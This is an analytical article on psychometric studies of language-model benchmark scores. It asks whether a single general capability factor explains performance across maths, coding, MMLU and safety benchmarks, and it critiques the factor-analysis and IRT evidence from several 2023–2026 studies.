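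A rival theory, the bifactor model, can also produce these six correlations. In this model, each score depends on a general factor and one specific factor, and all the factors are uncorrelated. The correlations are the same if the general loadings are about 0.77 and the specific ones about 0.45. The firm therefore can't tell from these four benchmarks whether language models have two related abilities or one general ability plus separate abilities in maths and coding. It would need more benchmarks, for which the two theories could imply different correlations.

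### Why variance, fit and prediction can disagree

In the example, there are three different answers to whether one number is enough. A one-factor model fails the test of fit because it doesn't reproduce the correlations, even though the first component accounts for 75% of the variance, which seems like strong support for a single number.

A third test is to hide some results and predict them from the rest. Suppose a language model scores one standard deviation above average on algebra and exactly average on both coding benchmarks. The firm would predict a geometry score 0.29 standard deviations above average using one factor, and 0.67 using two. For a model that is one standard deviation above average on all three benchmarks, the predictions are 0.86 and 0.89. A single score therefore loses a lot of information about models with uneven abilities, but almost none about models that are equally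 good at everything.

Adding factors to a statistical model almost always improves its fit to the data it was built on, so better fit alone is weak evidence for the extra factors. Testing how well the model predicts answers withheld from that data shows whether those factors captured anything that carries over.

### Epoch AI's correlations and components

Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on each pair of benchmarks in its collection and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. Epoch AI gives these two figures in opposite orders in two places, but only this order fits its statement that correlations are "nearly as high" across categories as within them. (It also gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15.)

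The small gap between 0.79 and 0.68 suggests that a benchmark's subject matters much less than whatever all the benchmarks have in common. But some of these correlations may come from as few as five models. If five models were ranked at random on two benchmarks, the rank correlation would be 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

The range of release dates also affects how closely benchmarks agree. Epoch AI's results for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Results for Fiction.liveBench cover only models released since December 2024, so other tests are more likely to rank them differently.

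Epoch AI also found that individual benchmarks' correlations with ECI range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because ECI is calculated from those same benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the scores behind ECI. The first component explained about half the variance, and its largest weights were all positive and similar, from 0.19 to 0.30. If every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73, the first component would explain about three-quarters of the variance. The actual share may be lower because the analysis left out benchmarks from before 2023 and models with fewer than eight scores.

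The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to tests of office tasks and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. If the component is real, a single number will tend to understate how well these Claude models handle computer tasks and overstate their maths ability.

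Both components are based partly on estimated scores. Epoch AI filled each gap in the table using the five models with the most similar scores on other benchmarks. This assumes that models with similar scores on the benchmarks they took would also score similarly on the missing ones, which is close to the claim being tested. It could also make models from the same developer look more alike than they are. Parallel analysis accounts for the filled-in scores only if its random tables have the same gaps, filled in the same way.

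### A table with no gaps

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran every model on every question to avoid missing results. Their dataset, WILD, has 65 models from 26 organisations and 109,564 questions from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance. Up to three components were larger than nearly all of those from random data.

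This is better evidence for a dominant common factor than Epoch AI's, because it doesn't depend on filled-in values. However, the models range from small ones with half a billion parameters to large commercial systems, and a wide range of ability makes the first component larger. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models.

The researchers then tested whether more dimensions help to predict results on new tasks. They compared a statistical model that gives each language model a single ability with one that gives it a general ability plus several further dimensions. They fitted both to 55 language models, gave each of the other ten a few questions, and predicted its accuracy on tasks it hadn't attempted. They repeated this with 20 random divisions of the language models.

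With well-chosen questions, the two methods were about equally accurate until each model had answered around 32 questions. By 128 questions, the method with more dimensions had an average error below 6 percentage points and was more accurate on every task the researchers compared. With only 16 questions, it was much more accurate on the MATH tasks but less accurate than the single-ability method on SQuAD, a reading test.

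The best number of dimensions depends partly on how much data there is. A few answers are enough to estimate a model's overall level but not its particular strengths, so extra dimensions mostly add noise. With more answers, those strengths become measurable and improve the predictions. If one number predicts as well as several, the reason may be that there were too few questions to measure those strengths.

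### Whether the common factor is shrinking

Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component's share has fallen as developers have built more specialised models. He collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. For most of the analysis by period, he used four of them: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a coding test.

| Period | Models with complete results | First component's share |
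|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The last figure is very weak evidence because, with only four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component with roughly 60% of the variance on average, by chance. Krakauer also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for this period, but the four eigenvalues must add up to 4, so if the first has 64% of the total, the second can be at most 1.44. He accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

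When he instead added models one at a time in order of release, keeping all the earlier ones, the share stayed above 90% and ended at 93.3%. The two results are compatible because the second table always includes old, weak models, which score poorly across the benchmarks.

A narrower range of models can reduce the first component's share of the variance even if the models are no more specialised. In the example with two maths and two coding benchmarks, suppose the firm keeps only models of fairly similar general ability, which halves the standard deviation of the general factor. If the specific talents and the noise stay the same, the first component's share falls from 75% to 55%. The second eigenvalue rises from 0.6 to 1.09, so an analyst using the Kaiser criterion would now report two factors, even though the benchmarks measure the same things as before.

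Krakauer also removed the part of each score that a straight-line trend in release date could explain. On a set of five benchmarks and 19 models, this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Some of the common factor therefore comes from newer models being better at everything, but most of it remains after this adjustment. Krakauer gives 40–60% as the typical share in tests of people.

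Another of his findings has a simpler explanation than specialisation. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The first component weights the benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. If five scores add up to zero for every model and have equal variances, their average correlation is always −0.25.

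The pairs that stay positive are more informative. MATH still correlated at 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K at 0.53 with HumanEval, which could point to separate abilities for hard reasoning and routine execution. However, when Krakauer analysed the periods separately, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third. With so few models, it's unclear whether the drop reflects a real change.

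### Six structures compared on the same answers

*AI Cartography* covers far more models, using answers to individual questions from over 4,000 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard. The questions came from six benchmarks, which were MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH, the hardest MATH problems, IFEval (following instructions) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about written scenarios). The researchers used confirmatory factor analysis to compare six theories of how the answers are related. Fitting the theories to thousands of questions at once would have been impractical, so they drew a small random set from each benchmark, fitted all six theories to those questions, and planned to repeat this 400 times with different questions.

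The table gives the median results. CFI measures how much better a theory explains the correlations than assuming there are none, and a common standard for a good fit is at least 0.95. SRMR is roughly the typical error in the predicted correlations, and should be no more than 0.08. AUC measures prediction on held-out data. It is the chance that the theory gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

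| Theory | CFI | SRMR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| One general ability | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| A general ability that acts through six benchmark abilities | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor: a general factor and six unrelated specific factors | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

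The researchers prefer the ordinary bifactor model, which has the best AUC and the second-best fit. It fits significantly better than every simpler theory in every repetition. The version with correlated specific factors fits the correlations better but predicts held-out answers much worse. The researchers regard it as a check on what extra flexibility can achieve.

The bifactor model is the best of the six, but it still misses the usual standards for two measures of fit, CFI and SRMR. It meets the standard for a third, RMSEA. The researchers argue that those standards come from studies with much smaller samples and fewer questions, so missing them may matter less here. They also acknowledge that in human data, bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor and absorb dependence between questions that is unrelated to ability.

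The predictions give little support to a general factor. A statistical model with six unrelated abilities fits the correlations very poorly but predicts held-out answers almost as well as the bifactor model (AUC 0.90 versus 0.91). A likely reason is that a language model's other answers on the same benchmark already show how good it is at that benchmark, whatever the cause. Predicting results on a benchmark the language model has never taken would be a harder test of a general factor.

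The very low AUC for six correlated abilities is also odd. This theory includes six unrelated abilities as a special case and adds only 15 correlations, which are easy to estimate from the roughly 3,000 models in each repetition. Ordinary overfitting shouldn't reduce its AUC from 0.90 to 0.55. Unstable estimates of the abilities seem a more likely explanation. If so, the result is weak evidence against correlated abilities.

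As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels that assign each question to a benchmark. Each fake benchmark had as many questions as the real one it replaced, but the questions came from all six real benchmarks. The flexible theories could still fit the shuffled data well, so a good fit doesn't by itself show that the specific factors correspond to what the real benchmarks measure.

The specific factors were also hard to measure. On held-out data, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the IFEval factor and 0.62 for MATH. The factors for MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MuSR were all below 0.30. Larger sets of questions would raise these figures, but at this test length we can learn little from most of the benchmarks about a model's abilities beyond its general level.

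Even the best theories left relationships between some answers unexplained, which violates the assumption of local independence. All six theories underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related. This could happen if a language model has a habit that affects questions in several benchmarks at once, for example mishandling a required answer format.

The researchers also ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for things like model size, type of training and who submitted the model. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's, and the two rankings put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the new ranking's top 1%. If the disagreement were spread evenly over the ranking, a correlation of 0.86 would leave about half of them there.

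This shows that two rankings can have a high rank correlation and still disagree about the top models, which are the ones a buyer cares about. It doesn't show that the leaderboard was wrong about 42 models. The general factor is meant to exclude specific skills, such as following instructions, which may be what put some of those models at the top. The estimate also takes account of size and origin, so a model that does better than similar models can still move down. Someone who wants to know which model gave the most correct answers should still use the leaderboard's scores.

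### One ability or two in MMLU

MMLU offers a narrower test, because all its questions have the same format. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated correlations between scores on 56 of its subjects across 4,272 models from the older Open LLM Leaderboard. The median correlation was 0.916, and the range was 0.489 to 0.991. Only about 2% of the models came from the official accounts of major developers. The rest were variants made by the community, mostly from a small number of original models.

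The MMLU audit, *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, split the questions into two groups. One group contained the 3,153 questions from the 19 subjects that MMLU's makers had classified as science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM), and the other contained the 10,889 questions from the remaining 38 subjects. The audit then fitted an IRT model with a separate ability for each group, using answers from 1,000 open-weight models.

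The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, and the data effectively ruled out a value above 0.99. Comparing equally long sets of questions without IRT, and correcting for noise, gave a similar correlation of 0.977. The abilities are therefore very closely related but not identical. If abilities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.965 means that two models chosen at random would rank in the same order on both abilities about 92% of the time.

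The audit also hid 5% of the answers and found that a statistical model with two abilities predicted them better than a model with one. The improvement was 243.6 nats (a unit of log-probability), far more than chance would produce. But averaged over about 700,000 hidden answers, it is equivalent to raising the probability assigned to the actual result from 70% to 70.02%. With this much data, a test can detect a second ability that barely changes the typical prediction.

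The standardised gap between the two abilities was less than 0.25 for 83.5% of models, but for Qwen2-72B it was 0.88 in favour of STEM. The single score describes most models well but misrepresents a minority that are unusually good at STEM subjects.

Of the 50 models with the highest total scores in the paper, 78% were also in the top 50 for STEM, so someone who chose from the overall list would have missed 22% of the top STEM models. Choosing 3,153 questions at random, instead of the STEM ones, gave an average displacement of 14.4%, and choosing whole subjects at random gave 22.4%. Any similar-sized group of subjects would therefore produce about the same displacement as STEM, and the paper doesn't treat the 22% as independent evidence of two abilities. The 22% is still a useful warning to anyone who relies on total scores but cares about particular subjects.

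The paper's conclusions go further than this evidence supports. It describes MMLU as primarily a test of "factual retrieval capacity" rather than reasoning ability, and calls the two "fundamentally separable". But it measured performance on STEM and non-STEM questions, which it calls imperfect stand-ins for reasoning and retrieval. College biology counts as STEM but requires a lot of recall, while formal logic tests reasoning but counts as non-STEM. The total score tracks non-STEM scores more closely than STEM scores partly because 78% of the questions are non-STEM.

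More direct evidence comes from the features of the questions. Nine measures of the text, such as how many reasoning steps it seems to require, explained only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. When the researchers allowed for guessing, questions with more apparent steps caused slightly more trouble for stronger models than for weaker ones, an effect they describe as "highly modest". The data support the conclusion that MMLU mostly measures a broad level of performance, along with a small but real difference between groups of subjects. They don't show that reasoning and retrieval are the same ability. A correlation of 0.965 could arise because developers have improved both together, and someone could still build a model that is good at only one.

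### Safety tests that also measure reasoning

The benchmarks in the studies so far mostly reward greater capability, which helps one factor dominate. Safety benchmarks often reward something else, such as refusing a harmful request. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, is a method for finding out which abilities individual questions depend on. The paper fits a multidimensional IRT model to the answers of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks.

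Nobody told the program which benchmarks were which. It found two main dimensions, one linked to the reasoning benchmarks and the other to most of the safety benchmarks, and they reappeared each time the researchers repeated the analysis. Here are some of the benchmarks' correlations with each dimension. The direction of a statistical dimension is arbitrary, so the signs in the safety column are the reverse of Ai2's, with higher values now meaning safer behaviour:

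| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and problem-solving | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

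BBQ is usually grouped with safety tests, but its scores correlate more strongly with general reasoning than scores on four of the six reasoning benchmarks do, including MATH. One BBQ question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A model can get it wrong by assuming that old people can't use phones, but also by losing track of who did what, so a low BBQ score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is biased.

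WMDP has the opposite problem. Its questions cover subjects such as biological weapons, and Ai2 scores models higher when they don't know the answers or refuse to give them. Models that are worse at reasoning tend to know less, so they get higher safety scores. If a "safety" composite averaged WMDP with BBQ, better reasoning would raise the BBQ score and lower the WMDP score, and the total might hardly change.

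A single benchmark can also contain different kinds of questions. In HarmBench, scores on requests for things like phishing emails correlate with the safety dimension, while scores on requests for copyrighted song lyrics correlate more closely with general reasoning.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers. A simpler method, which assumes that a model does as well on each question as on the whole benchmark, predicted 70% correctly. But the simpler method ignores differences in difficulty between questions, which even an IRT model with one ability would include. Comparing BenchMIRT with such a model would show how much of the 9-point gain comes from the second dimension. The ordinary average did slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their results on held-out questions.

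The choice of benchmarks also affects how many dimensions researchers find and what those dimensions are. Ten of the 16 benchmarks were safety tests, so a safety dimension had a good chance of appearing. The other six test reasoning and are the same ones *AI Cartography* used when it found a dominant general factor. We can't infer from either result how many abilities language models have in total.

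*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimates one ability per model separately for each of eight safety benchmarks, then runs a factor analysis on the estimates for all 134 models. This works if every question depends on only one ability. If a question about harm also rewards truthfulness, the estimate for that benchmark mixes the two, and the factor analysis may not separate them. BenchMIRT's results for BBQ and XSTest suggest that such mixtures are common.

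### The limits of older open-weight models

Much of this evidence comes from models that are now far behind the best. The leaderboard used in *AI Cartography* stopped accepting submissions in March 2025, and Ai2 used only models released by that month. The MMLU results come from an even older version of the leaderboard. The tests are mostly short questions with definite answers, whereas newer composites give a lot of weight to long tasks in which a model writes software or works through an office project.

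Current models may look less uniform. The leading ones differ less in general ability than a table of thousands of open-weight models, so differences in particular skills account for more of the variation between them. Developers may also train them more heavily for particular kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the general ECI but trails it on the software engineering version, which would be easier to explain with at least two abilities. But Krumdick and colleagues also tried their method on a reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, using eight tasks to predict eight others, and letting the model reason for longer didn't make its results noticeably harder to predict. This is some evidence, though from only one model, that the older structure hasn't disappeared.

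These studies can't show whether the firm's claim is true, because the claim is about language models released in 2026. The firm should collect those models' answers to individual questions, keeping one model per family, and compare a statistical model with a single ability against one with separate abilities for maths, coding and science. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, provides a useful procedure. It uses an exploratory model, whose dimensions are estimated from the data, and confirmatory models, which test whether factors named in advance can explain any gain in prediction. It compares these models on five random splits of the data, holding out a fifth of the answers each time.

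As well as hiding scattered answers, the firm should hide all of a model's coding answers and predict them from its maths and science results. Scattered answers alone are too easy to predict, because the model's other coding answers reveal a lot about them. If predictions that assume separate abilities are no more accurate than those that assume a single ability, the technical score loses little by combining the three subjects. If they are much more accurate for a few models with uneven strengths, the firm should publish the three scores separately for those models, even if the single number works for the rest.

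## Explaining why one factor dominates

Suppose the firm finds that a single factor predicts its language models' maths, coding and science scores about as well as three separate factors do. It still can't conclude that this factor is technical problem-solving ability. A strong first factor shows only that the scores rise and fall together, which could have several very different causes.

### How separate abilities can look like one

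Spearman inferred a general ability from the positive correlations between mental tests. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests also correlate positively without a general ability if each one draws on many small, independent abilities and any two tests share some of them.

Imagine nine such abilities, each with a variance of 1, and three tests whose scores are the sums of the abilities they use:

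| Test | Abilities it uses |
|---|---|
| Maths | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Coding | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Science | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |

Maths and coding share abilities 4, 5 and 6, so their scores have a covariance of 3. Each score has a variance of 6, which makes the correlation 3/6, or 0.5. The other two pairs of tests also share three abilities each, so they have the same correlation. The first principal component accounts for 67% of the variance, even though no ability contributes to all three tests.

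Adding more tests won't necessarily expose the difference. If there are thousands of small abilities, and two tests use randomly chosen shares of them, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, then on average

correlation = √p<sub>1</sub> × √p<sub>2</sub>

With one general factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on that factor. Thomson's abilities produce the same pattern, with each test's loading equal to √p, where p is the share of the abilities that the test uses. If every test used 73% of the abilities, every pair would correlate at 0.73, which is the median correlation Epoch AI found among its benchmarks.

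In this example, √p is also a test's correlation with the total of all the small abilities, so the general factor would still be a useful summary of how much a language model can do. But no single ability would correspond to it, and improving one small ability would raise some scores and leave the others unchanged.

It may seem implausible that tests of different subjects each use nearly three-quarters of all abilities. They don't have to if the abilities themselves are slightly correlated. Two tests that use ten abilities each, with none in common, correlate at 0.71 if every pair of abilities has a correlation of just 0.2:

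100 × 0.2 / (10 + 90 × 0.2) = 0.71

### What could connect language models' scores

There are at least four possible explanations for why one factor dominates. Every test might depend on one underlying ability. Larger models, trained with more computing power, might be better at many separate skills. Developers might improve many skills in each release because their customers want all of them. Or the same habits, such as giving answers in the required format, or the same training data, including leaked answers, might raise scores on many tests. More than one of these could be true, since extra computing power might work by increasing a single ability.

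None of these explanations guarantees that all scores rise together. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises models for refusing harmless requests that look harmful. The paper's eight safety benchmarks needed three factors, one of which was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses (0.01). The all-positive pattern therefore depends on which benchmarks an analyst includes. This doesn't count against a general ability, because willingness to refuse is more of a disposition than an ability.

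### The "deep" and "contingent" worlds

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is increase it. In a "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. They improve them all because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

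Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. One reason is that the second component in Epoch AI's data separated Claude models from OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. Burnham considers this weak evidence, and thinks developers' heavy spending on industry-specific training data may be stronger evidence. Developers would have less reason to buy data for each industry if one kind of training improved everything, but they might be buying it even though training on it does transfer widely.

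The best argument for the deep world comes from how language models learned most of their skills. Developers trained the models to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, and the models overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. No one had to build a separate system for summarising or answering questions.

Web text contains examples of almost every task that people write about, so a model could learn thousands of separate skills in one training run. Its scores would then have a common cause, the training, without depending on a common ability. Improvement on tasks that the training data didn't cover would be better evidence of a common ability.

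Burnham proposes a test along these lines. Researchers would find an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and check whether it correlates with the general dimension. It is hard to know what counts as unusual for a language model, since outsiders don't know what was in its training data. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the top models do badly on them. Choosing the unusual benchmark from the famous ones would then bias the test towards the contingent world.

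In the contingent world, developers have to invest in each improvement on each benchmark, so models would keep getting better at everything only while that investment continued. In the deep world, an advance in one area would bring advances in others without separate investment. The truth is probably somewhere in between. If the Claude pattern is real, the strict version of the deep world is false, because developers can change something other than a model's general level of ability, but one ability could still explain most of the differences between models.

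### What remains after accounting for size

Kearns tested whether the general factor is a stand-in for model size, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard that had complete results on 19 BBH tasks. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Two tasks about recalling the attributes of listed objects correlated at 0.93, while the sports understanding and Web of Lies tasks correlated at 0.11.

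Kearns then fitted an S-curve that predicts each task's score from size alone:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(log n − β)))

Here n is the number of parameters, c is the score expected from guessing, and α and β are the curve's slope and position. Size explained between 12% of the variation in scores on Web of Lies and 52% on Ruin Names, a task about humorous misspellings. Kearns subtracted the curve's predictions from the actual scores and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

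Three-quarters of the average correlation therefore remained, so the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation. But parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because two models with 7 billion parameters count as equally large even if one trained on ten times as much text. Some of the remaining correlation could come from differences in training, and some from format, because the leaderboard presents every BBH task as multiple choice.

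Next, Kearns built size into a factor model. In the resulting "structured capabilities model", each ability depends partly on size:

ability = w × log n + remainder

where w is how strongly size affects that ability. Kearns also transformed the scores so that they follow an S-curve instead of a straight line as ability increases. Both of the versions below use this transformation and have five factors:

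| Measure of fit | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |

AIC and BIC fall when a statistical model makes the observed scores more probable and rise with each extra parameter. Kearns concludes from their lower values that the version with size is the better explanation. But the two versions differ only in five extra parameters that link size to the five factors. The lower AIC and BIC show that a language model's size helps predict its scores, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that the general factor is only size. CFI and RMSEA get slightly worse because the version with size also has to account for how size relates to each of the 19 tasks.

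Kearns also argues that the dominant factor disappears. In a straight-line model without size, one factor accounts for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns calls the general factor "illusory" on this basis. However, the S-curve model without size gives almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change must come from the S-curve and not from accounting for size. An even split doesn't rule out a general factor either, because Kearns's method allows the factors to correlate. Correlated abilities can also be described as a general factor plus specific ones, as with the firm's four benchmarks.

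The prediction test is also less decisive than it first appears. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relationship between those abilities and scores on the missing task for the bottom 80% of models on that task, and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for a method based on principal components, and 3.56 for model size alone.

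The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but Kearns found that the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the total improvement came from a single task, Temporal Sequences. Without it, the average errors would be 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of including size, because the principal components used untransformed scores and had no separate term for error. To isolate that effect, Kearns would have to compare the structured model with the same S-curve model without size.

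The much larger error for size alone is more informative, because it shows that scores on other tasks contain a lot of information about performance on a new task that parameter count doesn't.

### Why removing size can remove ability

Subtracting the effect of model size makes sense if size is a confounder, an outside influence that makes unrelated abilities rise together. But size may instead be a cause of general ability, in which case subtracting it removes part of what the analyst wants to measure. Similarly, vocabulary and arithmetic scores are strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 15, and the correlation is weaker among children of the same age, but ten-year-olds really do know more words and more arithmetic than five-year-olds.

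One real ability could produce exactly the drop that Kearns found. Suppose every task has a loading of 0.8 on a single ability, so that any two tasks correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Suppose too that size explains 48% of the variance in that ability, and affects scores in no other way. It then explains 0.64 × 0.48, or 31%, of the variance in each task. After subtracting it, the correlation between two tasks is

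(0.64 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.48

We would get the same result if model size improved 19 separate skills by the same amount and something else, such as training data quality, made the remaining variation in those skills correlated. We can't tell which explanation is right from scores and sizes alone.

Model size plays a larger role in a newer set of tests. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models. The first component explained 39% of the variance and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Removing the effect of size reduced the component's share to 27%, so the tasks still had something in common that size didn't explain.

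If the factor mostly reflected model size, someone who interprets it as reasoning would learn little from a composite score that they couldn't learn from a parameter count. A buyer may not care whether a model is good because it is large.

### Why early studies found different numbers of factors

The dispute goes back to three studies that Kearns describes. Burnell and colleagues (2023) looked for factors without specifying them in advance. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) tested a structure based on human abilities. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used principal components to predict results on harder tasks.

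| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 34 tasks | Three correlated factors: language modelling, reasoning and comprehension |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, mostly MMLU subjects | A general factor plus one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 7 benchmarks | Three components, the first with about 80% of the variance |

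These results disagree less than they appear to. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two, so a general factor may underlie all three. Their statistical model also fitted poorly (CFI of 0.70), which they expected with so few language models. Ilić and Gignac first tried separate factors for human abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The structure that did fit included a factor on which every test loaded.

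Ruan and colleagues kept three components because that number gave the best predictions. The second and third together explained only about 17% of the variance, so an analyst who wanted a short summary could reasonably have kept just the first.

All three studies found a large common part, and two reported how it relates to model size. The comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of size, so size accounts for about half of the factor's variance. Size explained 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Other causes could account for much of the variance in both factors.

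### Whether the comparison with people holds

People's scores on cognitive tests also correlate, at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average according to Ilić and Gignac, compared with 0.73 in their own data on language models. But even similar correlations wouldn't show that the same ability produces them in both groups. Unlike people, language models can differ a hundredfold in a design feature like the number of parameters, and developers release new models each month to replace the ones that did badly.

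Before comparing people with language models, researchers need to check for measurement invariance, which requires that people and models with the same ability be equally likely to give each answer. Sühr and colleagues also describe a weaker version, metric invariance, which requires only that the loadings, or how strongly each item depends on the ability, be the same in both groups. An item can then be harder for one group than for the other. If invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the ability is different in the two groups.

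A language model can get average scores similar to humans' on a personality test even if it ignores the questions. On the 1-to-5 scales of one common test, human averages fall between 2.89 and 3.66. If a model answers 5 to everything, it scores 5 for extraversion on "I am talkative" and 1 on "I am quiet", which the test scores in reverse. Its average is 3, which is within the human range.

Hou and colleagues found a clear case of a test working differently for people and models. When asked to repeat nine digits in order, the models got 75% of the sequences right and people got 33%. When asked to repeat three digits in reverse order, which is much easier for people, the models got 61% right and people got 96%. A single level of memory can't explain why the models did better than people on the harder task but worse on the easier one. The digits stayed visible to the models, so repeating them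 in order may have required copying more than memory.

The same study tested whether tasks group together as psychologists would expect. In a group of 345 people, correlations between tasks of the same type, such as working memory, were 0.158 higher than correlations between tasks of different types. For the 54 models, the difference was −0.022. The gap between people and models could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.37. Comparisons with other groups of people gave mixed results.

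Psychologists' groupings of the tasks did not reliably improve predictions for new model families. About 15% of all possible groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. Grouping the tasks by answer format gave no reliable improvement either, so a shared format doesn't obviously explain the results. A simulation suggested that if psychologists' groupings were as strong in models as they are in people, they would usually have beaten random ones. These results are moderate evidence that human categories don't describe these models well, at least on these 13 tasks.

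Research on personality tests supports the same conclusion. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared the factors behind answers to two questionnaires from people and from three language models. They concluded that the questionnaires don't measure similar traits in people and models, and that the models may not have those traits. Ability tests could transfer to models better than personality questionnaires because they have right answers.

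Invariance can also fail for individual questions. An item shows differential item functioning when two groups of equal overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* describes a way to find such items and applies it to a school chemistry test and a quantitative test. Removing them could make total scores more comparable, but only if the remaining items measure the same thing in both groups.

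### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers can alter a language model's training and see which scores change, an option psychologists don't have with people. Kearns suggests a related approach, changing the internal mechanisms linked to a capability and observing the effects.

In a simple experiment, researchers could train one copy of a model on chemistry problems with correct answers and an identical copy on the same problems with the answers shuffled. Both copies would get the same practice at the format, but only the first could learn much chemistry from the answers. The researchers would then compare the copies' scores in law, coding and other subjects, using questions in several formats.

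The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| One underlying ability | If the training improves that ability, law and coding scores rise as well |
| Overlapping small abilities | Scores rise most on tests that need the same skills as chemistry |
| Developers improving everything separately | Only chemistry scores rise |
| Common format | Both copies improve on every test in the practised format |

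The researchers should repeat the experiment with each subject in turn, because chemistry might happen to share skills with coding. They should record the gains in a grid, with a row for each subject trained and a column for each subject tested. If there is one ability, the gains should have similar proportions in every row, with the largest always on the tests that depend on that ability most. If the abilities are separate, each model should improve only on the subject it was trained on.

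A failure to transfer would be harder to interpret. Brief training on chemistry might teach facts without improving the general ability, even if there is one. Training on a narrow subject can also worsen a model's performance on other subjects, which would hide any benefit to law. Mixing general text into both copies' training would reduce this problem.

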